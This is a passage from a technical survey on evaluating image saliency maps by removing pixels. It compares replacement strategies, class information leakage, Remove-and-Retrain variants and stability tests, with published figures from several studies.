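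Black patches can also distort a LIME map before the test begins, because LIME hides parts of the image to compute its scores. When Jain and colleagues ran LIME on the ResNet with eight different fill colours, the top-ranked patches agreed between colours barely more than randomly selected patches would.

Attention masking requires access to the model's internals and works only for architectures that can skip parts of their input. A transformer trained on complete images may also behave oddly when it receives only a tenth of the patches, so masking patches in random order remains a necessary comparison.

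### Choosing a replacement

For other networks, the tester has to put something in the gap.

| Replacement | In its favour | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Constant value, such as black or the average colour | Simple, fast and easy to repeat | Creates flat areas and sharp edges that the network may react to |
| Blur | Keeps the colours and avoids most hard edges | Leaves coarse shapes, which may still be evidence |
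| Pixels from another training image | Real image content, unrelated to what was there | May show an object of another class |
| Noisy interpolation from neighbouring pixels | Fast, and makes the gap hard to detect | Turns large gaps into smooth smears, and may keep some of the evidence |
| Generated infill | Looks most like a real image | Slow, and may restore the evidence or invent new evidence |
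| Attention masking | Needs no replacement pixels | Needs a suitable architecture |

The choice of replacement pixels affects what the test measures, as well as how realistic the image looks. A generative model fills the gap by guessing from the visible part of the image. If the tester removes a dog's ear, the generative model will probably paint another ear, and the classifier's probability of "dog" will barely change. The test then measures how much the ear adds to what the rest of the picture already implies. Pixels from an unrelated image don't depend on the rest of the picture, so the test measures what happens when the ear is really missing. Both tests are reasonable, but a saliency map can do well on one and badly on the other.

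Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, used the area under the random-order curve to measure how reliable a replacement is. A steep fall means that the network quickly stops predicting the original class, whichever patches are removed. Of the factors they varied, the choice of replacement changed this area the most, with an interquartile range of 0.188, followed by the number of patches (0.074), the choice of model (0.055) and the shape of the patches (0.037).

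They also found that a replacement's suitability depends on the model. Two ResNet-50 networks reacted very differently to patches of average colour. The standard one soon stopped predicting the original class. The other, trained with much stronger image distortions, kept predicting the correct class with confidence even when most of the picture was covered. The replacement that looks most natural to a person may therefore be unsuitable for the model being tested.

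The order of removal can also reverse a ranking. One comparison of three methods replaced the removed patches with pixels from other training images. Integrated Gradients ranked first when the researchers removed the most important patches first, and last when they removed the least important first. With diffusion infill, these two ranks were swapped.

Their remedy is to combine the two directions. Let $A_{\text{low}}$ be the area when the lowest-ranked patches go first, $A_{\text{high}}$ the area when the highest-ranked go first, and $R$ the expected area for random order. Reversing a random order gives another random order, so $R$ is the same in both directions and cancels:

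$$(A_{\text{low}} - R) + (R - A_{\text{high}}) = A_{\text{low}} - A_{\text{high}}$$

Blücher and colleagues call this difference the symmetric relevance gain, and report that it ranked methods consistently across 40 ways of covering parts of an image. However, the formula cancels only the average damage, so an unfaithful map can still score higher than a faithful one. In the X-ray example with damaging grey, the unfaithful lungs-first map gets 0.27, while the faithful marker-first map gets 0.21.

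### When the shape of the mask gives away the class

Suppose a network has to decide whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good saliency map highlights the object, so removing the highlighted pixels leaves a hole on the left in one class and on the right in the other. The object is gone, but the position of the hole still reveals the class. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) use this example in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* to introduce what they call class information leakage.

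Their argument rests on mutual information, $I(A;B)$, which measures how much knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask (which pixels are missing) and $x'$ the altered image. Then

$$I(x';C) = I(x';C \mid M) + I(M;C) - I(M;C \mid x')$$

The left side is all the information the altered image contains about the class, which limits how accurate any classifier can be on it. The first term on the right is the information in the pixel values once we know the mask, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information in the shape of the mask. The last is the information about the class that the mask would still add after we had seen the altered image.

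If the tester fills the removed pixels with a fixed colour, we can read the mask off the image. Knowing the mask then adds nothing, so the last term is zero and the information in the mask's shape counts in full towards the result. If the replacement hides the mask well, the last two terms nearly cancel. They can't always cancel exactly, because the mask and the remaining pixels may both depend on the class.

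The leak was large. Rong and colleagues trained a network on masks alone, without any pixel values, for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. With masks from one variant of Integrated Gradients, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with about 85% for a network trained on the full images.

Their method, ROAD (Remove and Debias), replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

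$$x_{i,j} = \tfrac{1}{6}\,(\text{sum of the 4 direct neighbours}) + \tfrac{1}{12}\,(\text{sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours})$$

Noisy interpolation replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, using weights that add up to 1. When neighbouring pixels are also missing, their equations depend on each other, so the software solves them together. It then adds a little random noise, because a network could otherwise learn to recognise pixels that are exact averages. A small network trained to find the replaced pixels made almost no errors when they were filled with a fixed colour, but many more with noisy interpolation.

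Rong and colleagues ranked eight saliency methods twice, once by removing the most important pixels first and once by removing the least important first. Without retraining, the correlation between the two rankings rose from 0.01 when removed pixels were replaced with a fixed colour to 0.58 when they were replaced by interpolation. They also compared these rankings with those from ROAR, which retrains the network on the altered images. With interpolation, the rankings with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.84 for removing the most important pixels first and 0.94 for removing the least important first. Testing one saliency method took about 33 seconds without retraining, compared with 3,903 seconds for ROAR.

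A network that hasn't been retrained can't learn to use information encoded in the masks, so leakage in the strict sense matters less. It can still react to the masks' shapes, as the ResNet's crossword puzzle predictions show, and interpolation reduces that damage too. Removing the half of the pixels that one map ranked lowest cut the original network's accuracy from 84.5% to 57.6% with a fixed colour, but only to 81.0% with interpolation. Those pixels should have mattered least, so most of the larger fall probably comes from the replacement colour.

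But on Food-101, a set of larger photographs of dishes, the two directions agreed slightly less with interpolation than with a fixed colour without retraining.

### Generated infill

Rong and colleagues also tried a generative adversarial network, a model trained to produce realistic images. It hid the masks best, but it added new patterns to a dog's body and produced visible faults when most of the image was missing. They recommended interpolation instead.

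Image generators have improved since then, but the choice of generator still matters. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) compares four generators for removing parts of images given to a seal detector. LaMa and FLUX.1-dev often produced unrealistic or incomplete fills, and SDXL was inconsistent. The researchers chose Stable Diffusion after looking at the results.

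A numerical check of realism can also mislead. *IBO* (2024), a study of infill for microscope images of tissue, compares each filled patch with the original using LPIPS, which measures how different two images look. But an infill that reproduced a tumour perfectly would get the best possible score while removing none of the evidence.

Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025), in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, avoid this by telling the generator what to paint. Their test works as follows:

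1. Find the classifier's first and second choices for the image, such as "dog" and "cat".
2. Remove between 10% and 50% of the patches, starting with those that the map for "dog" ranks highest.
3. Ask Stable Diffusion to fill the gaps, with "cat" as the prompt.
4. Give the map no credit unless the classifier now predicts "cat".
5. If it does, compute a new map for "cat". The credit is the share of its top-ranked pixels that lie either in the repainted area or among the top-ranked pixels of the original map for "cat".

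Requiring a particular new class excludes the "jigsaw puzzle" predictions that black patches cause. The researchers rescaled each test's scores to run from 0 to 1, then measured how far saliency methods scored, on average, from random order. On VGG, a convolutional network, the distance was 0.10 with average colour, 0.18 with deleted pixels, 0.42 with blur and 0.55 with their infill method. On a vision transformer, average colour and blur did about as well as the infill.

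On convolutional networks, SmoothGrad ranked first with the older replacements, while Grad-CAM or FullGrad, another gradient method, ranked first in the infill test. Cohen and colleagues suggest that SmoothGrad scatters its scores widely, so removing its top pixels damages the image more.

But their own test may favour compact maps. A generator can draw a convincing cat more easily in one large gap than in small scattered ones, whether or not the gap covers the pixels the classifier relies on. This would also increase a compact map's distance from random order. The credit in step 5 also depends on the saliency method being tested, so errors in that method can affect its own score.

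Across 656 responses from 22 participants, people generally preferred the maps that the test ranked highest. This is evidence that the maps are plausible, not that they are faithful. The test also works only for classes that the generator can draw, which were 661 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes for ResNet and VGG.

### Replacing pixels with adversarial values

In May 2026, Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026), in *AIM*, proposed filling the gaps from an adversarial copy of the image. To make the copy, they change the whole image in small steps that increase the network's error, while keeping each change within a fixed limit. They set the limit so that the complete copy reduces accuracy to about chance. If $m$ is 1 for removed pixels and 0 for the others, the test image is

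$$x' = (1 - m)\,x + m\,x_{\text{adv}}$$

They compared this with setting pixels to zero and with a version of ROAD's interpolation. The score is the area above the accuracy curve when the most important pixels are removed first, scaled by the total fall in accuracy, so higher is better. Scores are averaged over three image datasets and three convolutional networks.

| Order of removal | Zero | Interpolation | Adversarial values |
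|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.763 | 0.535 | 0.527 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.762 | 0.800 | 0.724 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.843 | 0.702 | 0.672 |

Grad-CAM does no better than random order when removed pixels are replaced with zeros. It does far better than random order with the other replacements, and it overtakes Integrated Gradients. The gap between Grad-CAM and random order is 0.265 with interpolation and 0.197 with adversarial values, so interpolation, the older replacement, does better on this comparison.

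Hsieh and colleagues judge the replacements partly by a different check. They remove pixels in a random order and then in the reverse order, and treat a difference between the two curves as a sign of bias. This check misses the kind of damage in the table because the reverse of a random order is equally random, so the curves should coincide on average however harmful the replacement is. For images, the difference was −0.001 with zeros, even though zeros made random removal as destructive as removal by Grad-CAM's ranking.

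Their evidence on consistency is stronger. They ranked the saliency methods in both directions of removal for 48 combinations of data, model and feature type, including sound recordings and brain signals. The two rankings agreed most closely with adversarial values in 30 of the combinations, but on ImageNet interpolation did better for all three networks.

Adversarial values also change what the test measures. The pixels that can do the most harm when altered to fool the network may not be the ones that supported the original prediction. The test could favor gradient-based methods, since the same gradients produce the adversarial copy.

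### Checking the tests against a known answer

All these comparisons rely on indirect signs, such as distance from random order or agreement between two directions, because nobody knows the correct map for a trained network. *AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) sets a network's weights by hand so that the correct map is known in advance. The images contain patches of several colours on a plain background, and the network predicts which patch colour covers the most pixels. It detects each colour and counts its pixels, so every pixel in a coloured patch matters equally and the background doesn't matter.

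They then added a fault that imitates how a trained network responds to unfamiliar input. Extra channels activate only for unexpected colours and feed into the counting stage through random connections. The network's output stays exactly the same on the original images but changes unpredictably when a removal test introduces a new colour.

The researchers ranked saliency methods by how well their maps matched the correct one, and again by three perturbation tests. The third test, Sensitivity-N, removes sets of features and checks whether the sum of their saliency scores matches the change in the output. The table gives the rank correlation between each test and the correct ranking.

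| Test | Replacement colours cause no fault | Replacement colours cause the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.81 | 0.65 |

Both columns use the same images and the same correct answer, and the network treats familiar colours the same way in both, so the fall in agreement comes from its response to unfamiliar colours. Insertion loses nearly all its value, perhaps because it starts from an image made entirely of replacement pixels.

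Even without the fault, insertion and deletion agree only moderately with the correct ranking, probably because they use only the order of the pixels, while the comparison with the correct map also uses the size of the scores. The experiment's network is much simpler than a trained one, and its random connections may exaggerate or understate how real networks respond to a grey square. The experiment shows that unfamiliar replacement values can spoil a test even when the model behaves perfectly on ordinary images, but the size of the effect on a trained network has to be measured on that network, with its own random-ranking baseline.

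## Retraining the model on the altered data

One way to deal with unfamiliar replacement values is to train the network on them. Once a network has been trained on thousands of pictures with grey gaps, a grey gap in a test picture is no longer out-of-distribution. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) built a removal test on this idea in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* and called it ROAR, for Remove and Retrain.

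### Remove and Retrain

1. Train a network, and compute a saliency map for every image in both the training set and the test set.
2. Choose a share of pixels to remove, such as 30%. In every image, replace that share with the average colour, starting with the pixels the map ranks highest.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images, with their original labels, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
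4. Do the same with randomly chosen pixels.
5. Repeat for other shares, and train several networks for each, because two training runs never give quite the same result.

A map does well if removing its top pixels lowers the new network's accuracy more than removing random pixels does. Hooker and colleagues used a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Food-101 and Birdsnap, a collection of bird photographs. They removed 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90% of the pixels and trained five networks for each setting. Together with a reverse test that keeps the top pixels, this took 540 altered datasets and about 2,700 training runs.

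The results for random removal show the reason for retraining. The original network classified 76.7% of intact ImageNet pictures correctly. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels reduced its accuracy to 0.5%, but a new network trained on such pictures reached 63.5%. The remaining pixels still contained enough information to identify most of the pictures, so most of the original network's drop in accuracy came from the unfamiliar input.

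The table gives the new networks' accuracy, in per cent, with 90% of the pixels removed. The Sobel filter is an edge detector. Guided Backprop is a gradient method that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network. SmoothGrad-Squared squares each noisy gradient map before averaging, and VarGrad takes the variance of the noisy maps.

| Pixels removed | ImageNet | Food-101 | Birdsnap |
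|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7 | 84.5 | 66.7 |
| Random | 63.5 | 68.4 | 38.1 |
| Sobel filter | 65.9 | 69.6 | 44.3 |
| Gradient | 66.8 | 78.4 | 56.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.2 | 80.9 | 60.3 |
| Guided Backprop | 70.4 | 75.7 | 59.8 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.1 | 8.3 | 12.4 |
| VarGrad | 10.4 | 15.7 | 9.2 |

The three basic methods do worse than random removal on every dataset, while SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad do far better.

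On Food-101, a new network reached 83.1% accuracy without the 90% of pixels that ordinary SmoothGrad ranked highest. A network trained on only the top 10% reached 83.3%. Both were nearly as accurate as a network trained on whole images, while one trained on a random 10% of pixels reached only 68%. If SmoothGrad had simply ranked the pixels badly, its bottom 10% should have been about as useful as a random 10%. Something in the procedure must have made the bottom-ranked pixels more informative.

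### A different network

Retraining solves the problem of unfamiliar input by training a new network on the altered data. However, the saliency maps explain the original network, while accuracy is measured on the new one, which may rely on different input features.

Hooker and colleagues used synthetic data to compare results with and without retraining. Only four of the 16 features contained information about the label. They removed the 12 uninformative features first, which they considered the worst possible order. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, so this order looked good. When they retrained the model, accuracy held until they began removing the informative features.

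Hooker and colleagues count this as a success for ROAR, but the original model did use the 12 features. All 16 features contain noise from the same source, and the fitted linear model gives weight to the 12 to subtract that noise from the other four. Removing the 12 disrupts this subtraction, but a retrained model can cancel most of the noise using the four informative features alone. ROAR correctly identified where the information about the label was, but a faithful map of the original model would have assigned some importance to the other 12.

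### Two copies of the same evidence

Duplicated features can make a faithful map score worse than a random one. Suppose the hospital scanner prints its marker in both top corners of each X-ray. Either marker alone gives the right diagnosis for 95% of films, and the lungs alone give it for 70%. The two diagnoses are equally common. The network relies mainly on the left corner, gives a little weight to the lungs and does not use the right corner, so a faithful map ranks the left corner first, the lungs second and the right corner last.

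The table compares this map with an unfaithful one that ranks both corners ahead of the lungs. It gives accuracy in per cent, assuming that the grey patches affect accuracy only by hiding information and that each new network makes the best use of the information that remains.

| Order of removal | New network, 1 area removed | New network, 2 removed | Original network, 1 removed | Original network, 2 removed |
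|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left corner, lungs, right corner (faithful) | 95 | 95 | 70 | 50 |
| Left corner, right corner, lungs (unfaithful) | 95 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Average over random orders | 95 | 87 | 87 | 72 |

With retraining, the faithful map does worse than random because each new network learns to use the copy of the evidence in the right-hand corner. The unfaithful map does best because it removes both copies. Without retraining, the faithful map does best.

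Text can also contain redundant information. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, give the example "The movie is great. I really liked it." If a map marks only "great" and the tester hides it, a new model can still use "really liked" to classify the review as positive. They conclude that a bad ROAR score does not show that the map is unfaithful, because redundant data can also cause one.

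Their remedy for redundancy, Recursive ROAR, computes new maps after each round of retraining. In the X-ray example, the new network relies on the right corner, so a faithful method now ranks that corner first, and removing it lowers accuracy to 70%. On a set of long medical records about diabetes, gradient maps passed the test only when the researchers recomputed them this way. However, each new map explains a different network from the one before.

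No saliency method was consistently best under Recursive ROAR either. The score is the area between the random curve and the saliency map's curve, as a percentage of the largest possible area. For RoBERTa, a language model, Integrated Gradients scored 57% on a sentence-pair task and −28% on artificial reasoning questions. The gradient scored 51% and 34% on the same tasks.

The pattern of removal can also reveal the label. Rong and colleagues showed this by training networks on the masks alone. With text, for example, a map might mark "bad" as evidence for a negative review, so the tester hides the word in negative reviews. Any review that still shows "bad" is then probably positive, and a new model can learn this. Madsen and colleagues argue that such leakage can make a map look less faithful than it is, but never more faithful.

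### A better score with less information about the model

A good ROAR score can also be misleading. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2026) describes the test as a causal chain. The image and the original network determine the saliency map, the map determines which pixels are removed, and the new network receives only the remaining pixels. The new network's accuracy depends on how much information those pixels contain about the label. The test does not check whether the removed pixels ranked highly in the map because the original network used them.

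They then consider processing a finished map, for example by blurring it, without looking at the network or the data again. Let $Z$ stand for the network and saliency method, $A$ for the map, $\tilde{A}$ for the processed map and $X$ for the image. A standard result in information theory, the data processing inequality, gives

$$I(Z; \tilde{A} \mid X) \le I(Z; A \mid X)$$

For a given image, the processed map can't contain more information about the network than the original map did. But its ROAR score can still improve, as a small counterexample shows:

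- An image has two pixels, each 0 or 1 at random, and the label is the value of the first pixel.
- Depending on the network, the map is either (2, 1) or (1, 2), with equal probability. The tester removes the pixel with the higher score.
- If the map is (2, 1), the label is gone and a new network can only guess, with 50% accuracy. If the map is (1, 2), the label is still there and a new network reaches 100%.
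- Now replace both scores with their sum, 3, and subtract a tiny amount from the second. The map is the same for every network, so it contains no information about any of them. The tester always removes the first pixel, and accuracy is always 50%.

The processed map gets the better score because it always favours the first pixel, where the label happens to be. This proves that the score can improve while the map loses all its information about the network, but not that this happens often in practice.

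To find out, Song and colleagues tested maps on three image datasets. They began with two kinds of random removal, neither of which used a map. One removed scattered pixels and the other removed a single rectangle of the same total area. These are the new networks' accuracies, in per cent, on CUB-200, a set of bird photographs:

| Share removed | Scattered pixels | One rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6 | 65.9 |
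| 30% | 72.7 | 43.8 |
| 50% | 71.0 | 28.2 |
| 70% | 67.7 | 17.1 |
| 90% | 62.0 | 5.3 |

A network can infer a missing pixel from its neighbours, but it can't recover an entire missing object, such as a bird. A saliency map that highlights one compact region therefore has an advantage over scattered random pixels, even if the map doesn't depend on the network at all.

Blurring makes a map's top pixels more compact. Song and colleagues found that blurring the maps slightly improved ROAR scores in 76 of 81 comparisons, and that replacing each pixel's score with the highest score nearby improved them in 74. The corresponding counts for ROAD, the interpolation test, were 78 and 76. Without processing, the roughness of the maps accounted for 82 to 95% of the variation in accuracy between methods, depending on the dataset and the share of pixels removed. Grad-CAM maps were an exception to the effect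 of blurring, probably because they are already coarse.

Blurring could also make a noisy map more accurate, just as averaging several thermometer readings usually gives a better estimate of the temperature even though it adds no information. The 76 improvements therefore don't prove by themselves that ROAR is biased. The comparison of scattered pixels with rectangles is stronger evidence of bias, because neither contained any information about a network.

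*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already suggested the same bias. Its InputIBA method scored slightly below Grad-CAM on CIFAR-10, and smoothing the InputIBA maps closed the gap. The bias may also partly explain why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did well, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that both tended to remove whole objects. The only baselines in that comparison were scattered random pixels and an edge detector. Song and colleagues recommend publishing a measure of each map's roughness beside its ROAR score. Testers could also use random rectangles as a second baseline.

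### Negative scores

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, offer an explanation for the poor results of the basic methods. If a tester keeps the signs of the scores and removes the highest-scoring pixels first, the pixels that count most against the explained class are removed last, even though they often matter a great deal.

In handwritten digits, part of a "7" looks like a "1", so a map for "7" may give that stroke a negative score. In a real "1", the same stroke supports the class, so it gets a positive score and is removed early. The stroke then remains mainly in pictures of "7", and a retrained network can learn to treat this previously weak evidence as strong evidence for "7". This would help to explain why the bottom tenth of SmoothGrad's ranking was so informative on Food-101. Hooker and colleagues also found that squaring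 the basic maps, which removes the signs, brought them slightly ahead of random, which fits this explanation.

Cai and colleagues propose several changes:

- Keep the highest-ranked pixels and remove the rest, so that a good map gives high accuracy.
- If the test removes important pixels, rank them by absolute value.
- Continue training the original network briefly instead of starting again.
- In the cheapest version, train only its last layer, on a tenth of the data and for a tenth of the time. This makes the test about 100 times faster.

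The extended version of *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) gives the accuracies, in per cent, with 90% of the pixels removed. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits.

| Dataset and test | Random | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, remove highest, retrain (lower is better) | 78.6 | 88.9 | 89.3 | 97.0 |
| MNIST, keep highest, retrain (higher is better) | 78.6 | 94.4 | 97.3 | 99.0 |
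| MNIST, keep highest, last layer only (higher is better) | 32.9 | 59.2 | 74.2 | 96.5 |
| CIFAR-10, remove highest, retrain (lower is better) | 63.3 | 74.1 | 84.2 | 79.5 |
| CIFAR-10, keep highest, retrain (higher is better) | 63.3 | 72.6 | 83.5 | 83.9 |
| CIFAR-10, keep highest, last layer only (higher is better) | 19.1 | 19.8 | 23.9 | 31.6 |

On MNIST, Integrated Gradients goes from last place to first when the test keeps the top pixels instead of removing them.

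Training only the last layer also keeps the tested network closer to the one that the maps explain. In the X-ray example, a map that wrongly ranked the right corner first would pass a keep-and-retrain test, because a new network could learn to use that corner. But a new last layer can't use the marker there if the original network's earlier layers don't detect it, so the map would fail.

The evidence that these tests are more accurate is weaker than it looks in the table. Cai and colleagues expected Integrated Gradients to beat SmoothGrad, and SmoothGrad to beat the gradient, on theoretical grounds, and they treat agreement with this order as a sign of a good test. But a test of saliency methods should help establish that order. On MNIST, Integrated Gradients could also score well for a simpler reason. With a black baseline, it gives every black background pixel a score of exactly zero, so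 its top pixels tend to trace the digit, whatever the network does. Even when the test keeps the top pixels, their positions can still reveal the label.

On ImageNet, the researchers combined the last-layer tests for keeping and removing pixels into one score, the area between the two accuracy curves. Integrated Gradients scored 21.5 on a ResNet-50 but only 3.3 on a Swin transformer. A version that averages over noisy paths scored about 30 on both models. Cai and colleagues blame the low score on the method's straight path from baseline to input. In their example, the function $(x_1 - x_2)^2$, the two features always cancel on the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so both score zero, although changing either one would change the output.

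### Training with missing words from the start

A tester who controls the original training can avoid training a second model. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) proposed this for text. For each example in a training batch, they add a copy that has the same label but keeps only a random 5, 10, 20 or 50% of the words. The model learns to handle missing words, so the tester can use it for both the explanations and the removal test.

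Their argument for retraining differs from Hooker and colleagues'. They say that when a trained model loses confidence after a word is removed, the removal undoubtedly caused the loss, but they question how to interpret it. Suppose a model learns the sentiment of single words and never sees the special token that stands for a hidden word. Its response to that token depends on its random starting weights and training settings, not on anything it learned from the data, but people who read a saliency map expect it to show what the model learned.

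The extra training lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets. When the researchers hid random words, the models with this training were up to 22.9 points more accurate than the ordinary ones, and the method of hiding the words made little difference.

The change also affected the explanation scores. One of these, sufficiency, is the fall in the model's confidence when only the chosen words remain, so lower is better. On SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, LIME scored 20.0 and Integrated Gradients 43.8 on the ordinary models. On the new models they scored 27.1 and 32.9, so the gap shrank from 24 points to 6. A search that tried random sets of words and kept the best scored −1.5 on the ordinary models, meaning they were slightly more confident with most of the words missing than with the full text. The same search scored 15.4 on the new models. Hase and colleagues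 take this as evidence that unfamiliar inputs make the score easier to exploit. The new models may also use different evidence, so part of the change may not be a correction.

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, extended the idea by hiding between none and all of the words in half of each training batch. They found no loss of accuracy on 16 datasets, although training took roughly twice as many passes through the data. They also tested whether the model's internal activations on masked texts resembled those on masked texts from the validation set. This check matters because training hides words at random, while a removal test hides the words that a saliency map selects. After the new training, the masked texts passed consistently, except on a few datasets when every word was hidden. The test can give a clear warning that inputs are unfamiliar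 to the model, but passing it doesn't prove that they are familiar.

Random masking also has an advantage over ROAR in that the hidden positions in the training data don't depend on the label, so the model can't learn to infer the label from them. But this approach explains the specially trained model, so it can't show whether the maps of an ordinary model already in use are faithful. To benefit from it, the owner would have to replace that model with the specially trained one.

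### What a ROAR score measures

Sarpong and Commey consider ROAR one of the more defensible tests of faithfulness because it controls for the change in the input distribution. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, points out that retraining measures how informative the selected features are on average and doesn't directly assess explanations of individual predictions. *GANMEX* (2020), a paper on baselines for saliency maps, likewise treats ROAR as a measure of how well a method finds the key features of a dataset.

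Retraining is the right measurement for someone deciding what data to collect, or whether removing a feature will stop future models from using it. If the hospital covers the left corner of every film and retrains, accuracy stays at 95%, which shows that another shortcut remains. An auditor who wants to know whether the current network uses the left corner needs to test that network. Retraining only its last layer is a compromise that works best when the earlier layers still respond normally to the altered films.

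## Keeping only pairs whose prediction is unchanged

The simplest way to stop changed predictions from distorting a re-explanation test is to discard the pairs in which the top class changed. This makes comparisons between saliency methods on one model fairer, but it can bias comparisons between models, because the remaining images differ from model to model.

### The filter and the retention rate

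1. Choose the perturbation and its strength in advance, and apply it to every image.
2. Run the model on both versions and keep the pair only if the top class is the same.
3. Compute a map for that class on both images, and compare the maps.
4. Publish the average similarity together with the retention rate $r$, the share of pairs that passed step 2.

The filter doesn't need the true labels. It keeps a pair even if the model gives the same wrong answer twice, because a saliency map can be faithful to a wrong prediction.

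Let $S$ be the average similarity over all pairs, $S_{\text{keep}}$ the average over the retained ones and $S_{\text{drop}}$ the average over the rest. Then

$$S - S_{\text{keep}} = (1 - r)(S_{\text{drop}} - S_{\text{keep}})$$

If similarity runs from 0 to 1, filtering can change the average by at most the share of pairs it discards. Discarding 4% of pairs changes it by at most 0.04, while discarding 70% could change it by as much as 0.7.

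Weaker perturbations preserve more predictions. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) applied salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, to only three pixels per image so that accuracy would stay roughly constant. But individual predictions can still change, so the tester still needs to filter out pairs whose predictions differ.

Filtering can also make maps look less stable. Quantus, a software toolkit for evaluating explanations, has an option that gives an image no score if its prediction changes. A tutorial applies this option to Integrated Gradients, using 20 noisy copies of each photograph, and eight of the 20 photographs whose results it prints lose their score. The score is the average change in the map, so lower means more stable. Without filtering, those eight average 0.0047 and the other 12 average 0.0074, so filtering raises the overall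 average from 0.0064 to 0.0074. This may be because the score depends on the size of the values in the map, and a map with small values can change less.

### Which class to explain

A tester who keeps pairs whose prediction changes, perhaps to study them separately, has to decide which class to explain. Suppose a photograph shows a dog and a cat. The logit for "dog" is 2.0, all from the dog's part of the picture, and the logit for "cat" is 1.9, all from the cat's part. Slightly darkening the dog lowers the "dog" logit to 1.8, so the prediction changes to "cat".

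| Map | Score of dog region | Score of cat region |
|---|---|---|
| "Dog", original image | 2.0 | 0 |
| "Dog", darkened image | 1.8 | 0 |
| "Cat", darkened image | 0 | 1.9 |

If we explain the original class, "dog", on both images, the two maps are almost the same, as they should be, because the model's evidence for that class is still in the same place. The maps don't overlap at all if we instead explain each image's own top class.

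Explaining the originally predicted class for both images measures whether the evidence for that class has changed. Explaining the class predicted for each image measures how much the heatmap shown to a user would change, since most software explains the top class. Someone designing that display may want the second measure, but it can't distinguish an unstable saliency method from a changed prediction.

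With two classes, the result can reverse depending on whether the tester keeps the gradients' signs or takes absolute values. The two probabilities add up to 1, so the gradient of one is the negative of the gradient of the other. Suppose the perturbation moves the probability of "pneumonia" from 0.51 to 0.49, which changes the predicted class but hardly changes the gradients. The maps for each image's predicted class then have a rank correlation close to −1 with signs kept and close to +1 with absolute values.

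Explaining the originally predicted class works less well after a strong perturbation. If the probability of that class is close to zero, its gradient is usually tiny too, and rescaling the map magnifies the remaining noise. Explaining the class's logit instead avoids this particular problem.

*Robustness of Visual Explanations to Common Data Augmentation* (2023) uses the same target class for every altered version of an image, and compares the change in that class's saliency map with the change in its probability. Quantus also uses the class predicted for the original image. When the prediction is unchanged, both images in a pair have the same predicted class, so the tester doesn't have to choose between explaining the original prediction and the new one.

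### The Feature Attribution Stability Suite

In April 2026, Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar published the largest test of this kind covered here, the Feature Attribution Stability Suite (FASS). They tested Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM, LIME and GradientSHAP, which uses gradients to approximate SHAP. The models were three convolutional networks (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and ConvNeXt-Tiny) and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16).

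The study used 40,000 ImageNet photographs, 10,000 small CIFAR-10 pictures enlarged to the same size, and up to 30,000 photographs from COCO, which often show several objects. It applied the five perturbations described earlier to each image and computed about 6.4 million maps in all.

The composite score is the plain average of SSIM, the rescaled Spearman correlation and the top-100 Jaccard overlap. These are the published averages over retained pairs:

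| Dataset | Method | SSIM | Spearman, rescaled | Jaccard | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Grad-CAM | 0.885 | 0.966 | 0.314 | 0.722 |
| | Integrated Gradients | 0.706 | 0.603 | 0.060 | 0.457 |
| | GradientSHAP | 0.681 | 0.570 | 0.037 | 0.429 |
| | LIME | 0.342 | 0.582 | 0.072 | 0.332 |
| CIFAR-10 | Grad-CAM | 0.830 | 0.899 | 0.423 | 0.717 |
| | Integrated Gradients | 0.799 | 0.700 | 0.121 | 0.540 |
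| | GradientSHAP | 0.762 | 0.643 | 0.078 | 0.494 |
| | LIME | 0.363 | 0.625 | 0.131 | 0.368 |
| COCO | Grad-CAM | 0.810 | 0.881 | 0.321 | 0.671 |
| | Integrated Gradients | 0.703 | 0.579 | 0.051 | 0.444 |
| | GradientSHAP | 0.690 | 0.555 | 0.031 | 0.426 |
| | LIME | 0.333 | 0.553 | 0.065 | 0.320 |

Grad-CAM ranks first on every dataset. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar suggest that its coarse maps smooth out small changes. They also conclude that the choice of saliency method affects stability more than the choice of network does.

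The supplement gives a retention rate for each network. Averaged over the four networks, the rates in per cent are:

| Dataset | Rotation | Shift | Brightness | Noise | JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 55 | under 0.1 | under 0.1 | 71 | under 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 35 | 0.2 | 2.3 | 20 | under 0.1 |
| COCO | 58 | under 0.1 | under 0.1 | 76 | 3.0 |

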